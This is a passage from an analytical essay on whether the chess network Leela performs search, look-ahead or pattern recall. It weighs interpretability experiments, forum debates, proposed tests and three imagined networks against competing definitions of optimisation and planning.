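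If a network searches and its first line succeeds, its activations may contain only that line. Jenner and colleagues used puzzles that Leela solves, so finding one line in its activations is compatible with a search that stopped early. A better test would use pairs of similar positions, one where the most tempting line works and one where a small change refutes it. If Leela searches, a second line should appear in later layers in the refuted case. Bush and colleagues did something similar when they blocked their Sokoban agent's planned route with a new wall, and the agent formed another route.

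Leela probably has too few layers to examine many lines one after another. In the puzzles with one good line, information about the third move reaches the first move's square only around layer 12 of 15. If a second line then took as long as the first, it would not be finished by the last layer. A transformer that compares lines of this length would have to compute much of them in parallel.

A commenter on the post about the paper by Jenner and colleagues suggested that a network that can follow one line should be able to follow several at once, since networks tend to have more computing power than they need, and asked whether anyone had found evidence of this in Leela. Cruz's experiments on positions with two good moves are a partial answer. The same commenter pointed to a 2024 study of chess networks without external search, in which performance seemed to stop improving at about eight layers.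 The commenter took this as a sign that deeper look-ahead is hard to learn when every layer has its own weights. It might help to reuse the same weights in every layer, much as the Sokoban agents reuse theirs from one tick to the next.

### Options held only as scores

The claim that the network represents only one line usually rests on a failure to detect others, and probes and patches can miss them in several ways described in earlier sections. But a network that does represent only one line could still compare options.

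Suppose a network works out the bishop line and estimates its value at 0.75, gives every other move a quick score based on the current board, and plays the move with the highest number. Its activations contain one line and about thirty scores. Chess programs also use quick estimates, but at the ends of the lines they calculate, while this network uses them for every first move except one. The network compares options if an option can be a single output, as Hubinger and colleagues allow, but not if an option has to be a line of play. Jenner describes a similar hypothetical network, which checks one line and falls back on a safe move, and says only that it "arguably" isn't search.

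Jenner also described to Filan two procedures that his experiments can't distinguish. In one, the network identifies a checkmate that would be good to play later and works out what it has to do now to prepare for it. In the other, it finds good follow-ups to several possible current moves and uses them to evaluate those moves. Only the second is clearly a comparison. The first could be a search if the network had to choose among several possible preparations, but it could also be a chain of forced steps. The tree-climbing transformer that Brinkmann and colleagues studied follows such a chain upward from the goal and finds the correct path without comparing options.

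### Whether Leela found the line or recalled it

Someone can accept that Leela represents and uses a line but still argue that the search took place before the forward pass. Leela's policy network learned to predict the results of a tree search, and Jenner and colleagues report that the version they studied learned from searches guided by an earlier network. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes the later network BT4 in the same way and concludes that it "only imitates the recorded search statistics". On this reading, Leela resembles a player who has memorized opening theory and knows why the first move of a line is good, but who did not find the line herself.

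Taken literally, this can't be right, because the training data for a position don't contain the line. During training, the policy network tries to minimize

loss = −Σ π(m) · ln p(m),

where π(m) is the share of the search's visits that went to move m, p(m) is the probability the network gives that move, and the sum runs over all legal moves. The loss is lowest when p equals π. In the rook position, the target might be 60% for the bishop capture, 35% for the knight capture and 5% for the rest. It doesn't mention a7 or a8. If Leela represents a7 before it moves, it must have learned to do so because that helped it predict the three numbers. Positions from later in the same game also appear in the training data, so Leela can learn what to play after the capture, but it sees each position separately.

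Leela also can't be recalling whole positions in most cases. Sandmann and colleagues judge that the forgotten puzzles most likely never occurred in training, yet Leela represented the solution's continuation in most of them.

The stronger version of the recall reading is that Leela recognizes multi-move patterns. The commenter who argued this compared it with human play, saying that in a fast game they would instantly play the puzzle's knight move to g6 after checking that the pattern's conditions hold. Calculation feels different because it takes effort and goes through imagined positions one after another, so it can reveal things that past experience would not have predicted.

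The same disagreement arose in another forum thread, where one participant argued that a network would have no reason to look ahead along a line unless it was going to compare it with others, so look-ahead is already evidence of search. Another replied that lines in chess are often sequences of nearly forced moves. The network could learn from the tree search which features of a position signal a strong line and use them to recognize the line early, without comparing anything. The first participant then withdrew the claim that the paper was evidence of search. The reply is convincing because a network rewarded for predicting the outcome of a comparison doesn't have to make the comparison.

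Recall is a much weaker explanation for the Sokoban agents, because they learned from reward and had no moves from an external search to imitate. On a level much larger than any in its training, the agent that Taufeeque and colleagues studied extended routes square by square and abandoned one that failed. It can't have stored that complete route, although it did learn the local rules that build routes.

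### Tests that could tell the two apart

As a test, the commenter proposed training a network to predict both the best move and whether the position contains a forced checkmate, with one tactical pattern removed from the checkmate examples but left in the move examples. A network that looks ahead could play through the moves it predicts, recognize that the final position is checkmate and give the right answer. The commenter expected a network that relies on patterns to fail almost every time, because its training would not have linked this pattern to checkmate.

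Jenner replied that the outcome would depend on how broad the missing pattern is and how much computation the two predictions share. He expected the network to generalize correctly if the pattern was very narrow, but was much less sure about a broad one, such as all checkmates on the back rank. A network that has seen a bishop block a rook's checkmate on h4 might fail to recognize the same block on h3, or it might recognize it anywhere on the h-file, for every rook checkmate, or even when the rook attacks a trapped queen. Jenner sees no clear point in this range where look-ahead begins. The commenter answered that breadth doesn't matter, only whether the network can handle combinations it has never seen. The most useful version of the test would therefore use a combination the network has never seen, made up entirely of parts it has seen.

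Cruz also says that his results can't settle whether Leela plans or matches sophisticated patterns, and he suggests testing it on positions outside the training data and on versions of chess with slightly different rules. A new rule would require some retraining, which researchers could use as a test by briefly training Leela on positions where the rule affects only the immediate move, then testing it on positions where the rule matters two moves later. The change should carry over if Leela works out lines from its knowledge of how pieces move, but if it recognizes stored combinations, those would still reflect the old rules.

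His existing results contain some evidence against stored lines. The head L12H12 seems to respond to certain sequences of captures whether they occur on moves one to three, three to five or five to seven. This suggests that Leela reuses one mechanism at several depths, which takes less capacity than storing a separate pattern for each. But the mechanism only moves information between squares, and it could do that for a line Leela had recognized as a whole.

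*Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* tests Leela's two outputs against each other. If the policy network picks the first move of a checkmate because it has found the checkmate, the value head should give the position a high chance of winning. The post uses composed chess problems, which should be harder to solve from familiar patterns because they differ from ordinary games. Of 193,704 problems, 1,895 had ordinary rules and exactly one winning move. Leela chose the right first move in a little over half of these.

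The value head gave White an average winning chance of about 40% in the problems Leela solved and about 30% in those it didn't. For solved problems, the figure was the same however many moves the checkmate took. It fell to nearly zero when White had far fewer pieces, even though White was winning in every problem. Leela also solved the longer checkmates more often than the shorter ones, although longer checkmates are usually harder for people and search programs. The post concludes that deliberate calculation can't account for a substantial part of Leela's strength, but that look-ahead could occasionally contribute.

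Jenner, replying in the comments, guessed that the problems were too hard for Leela and that it often found the first move by luck, because the move looked natural. His team had used the weaker network to filter out such cases. He thought it quite plausible that look-ahead explains only a small part of Leela's strength, but did not accept that the post had ruled out a larger share. The low winning chances are evidence against the idea that Leela has usually found the checkmate when it picks the right move in these problems. They are weaker evidence about positions like those in his dataset, since composed problems are designed to defeat natural-looking ideas. The value head also learned to predict game results, and players sometimes lose from winning positions, so it might not be certain of a win even with access to the full line.

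### Several lines without search

Representing several lines doesn't establish search, even if representing one doesn't rule it out. A program could store a table with three good lines for each of a million positions. When one of these positions comes up, it copies all three lines into memory and plays the first move of the top one. It holds several candidates with their continuations, and keeps track of which moves belong together, without evaluating the lines or choosing between them. It searches the table for a matching position, but it doesn't search for a good move.

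In comments on the post with the composed problems, Jenner described a range from a table of this sort to a brute-force tree search without rules of thumb, and placed Leela somewhere in between. Finding two lines in the same layer would therefore not show where a network falls on this range. Cruz found that Leela uses the rival's continuation to score the rival, but even this doesn't show how Leela produced that continuation.

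### Three imagined networks

The definitions are easier to compare on networks whose inner workings are known. All three networks below play the bishop capture in the rook position.

The *line extender* starts from the most promising first move, works out the line e7, h6, a7 and estimates White's chances at the end of that line. It plays the capture if the estimate is above 0.5 and otherwise makes a quiet king move. The *line table* recognizes the position and retrieves three stored lines, with the bishop line at the top. The *move scorer* scores each legal move on features of the current board, such as whether the move captures an undefended piece, and plays the highest-scoring one.

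| Network | Hubinger and colleagues | Jenner and colleagues | Bush and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line extender | Optimiser only if its estimate is an explicit objective and the king move counts as an option | Look-ahead, but not search | Planning |
| Line table | Not an optimiser, because it scores nothing | Neither look-ahead nor search | Not planning, because it evaluates nothing |
| Move scorer | Probably not an optimiser | Neither look-ahead nor search | Not planning, because it forms no sequence of actions |

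The move scorer is the least obvious case under Hubinger and colleagues' definition of optimization, because picking the highest-scoring output from a set seems to fit it. An image classifier does the same with its labels, though, and they say that such networks do not, in general, perform optimization. The scores are the result of the computation, whereas an explicit objective would be something the network uses to evaluate options.

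The line table holds the most lines but meets none of the definitions, while the line extender holds one line and meets the definition of planning. If the table also estimated White's chances at the end of each stored line and played the line with the highest estimate, Jenner and colleagues could call it search and Bush and colleagues could call it planning, even though it would still store the same three lines. It would also be an optimiser if the estimate came from an explicit objective.

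A probe would find the same third moves in both versions of the table, but an intervention could distinguish them. If a researcher altered the activations so that the bishop line appeared to end badly, the version with the extra step would switch to another line, while the original table would still capture the bishop.
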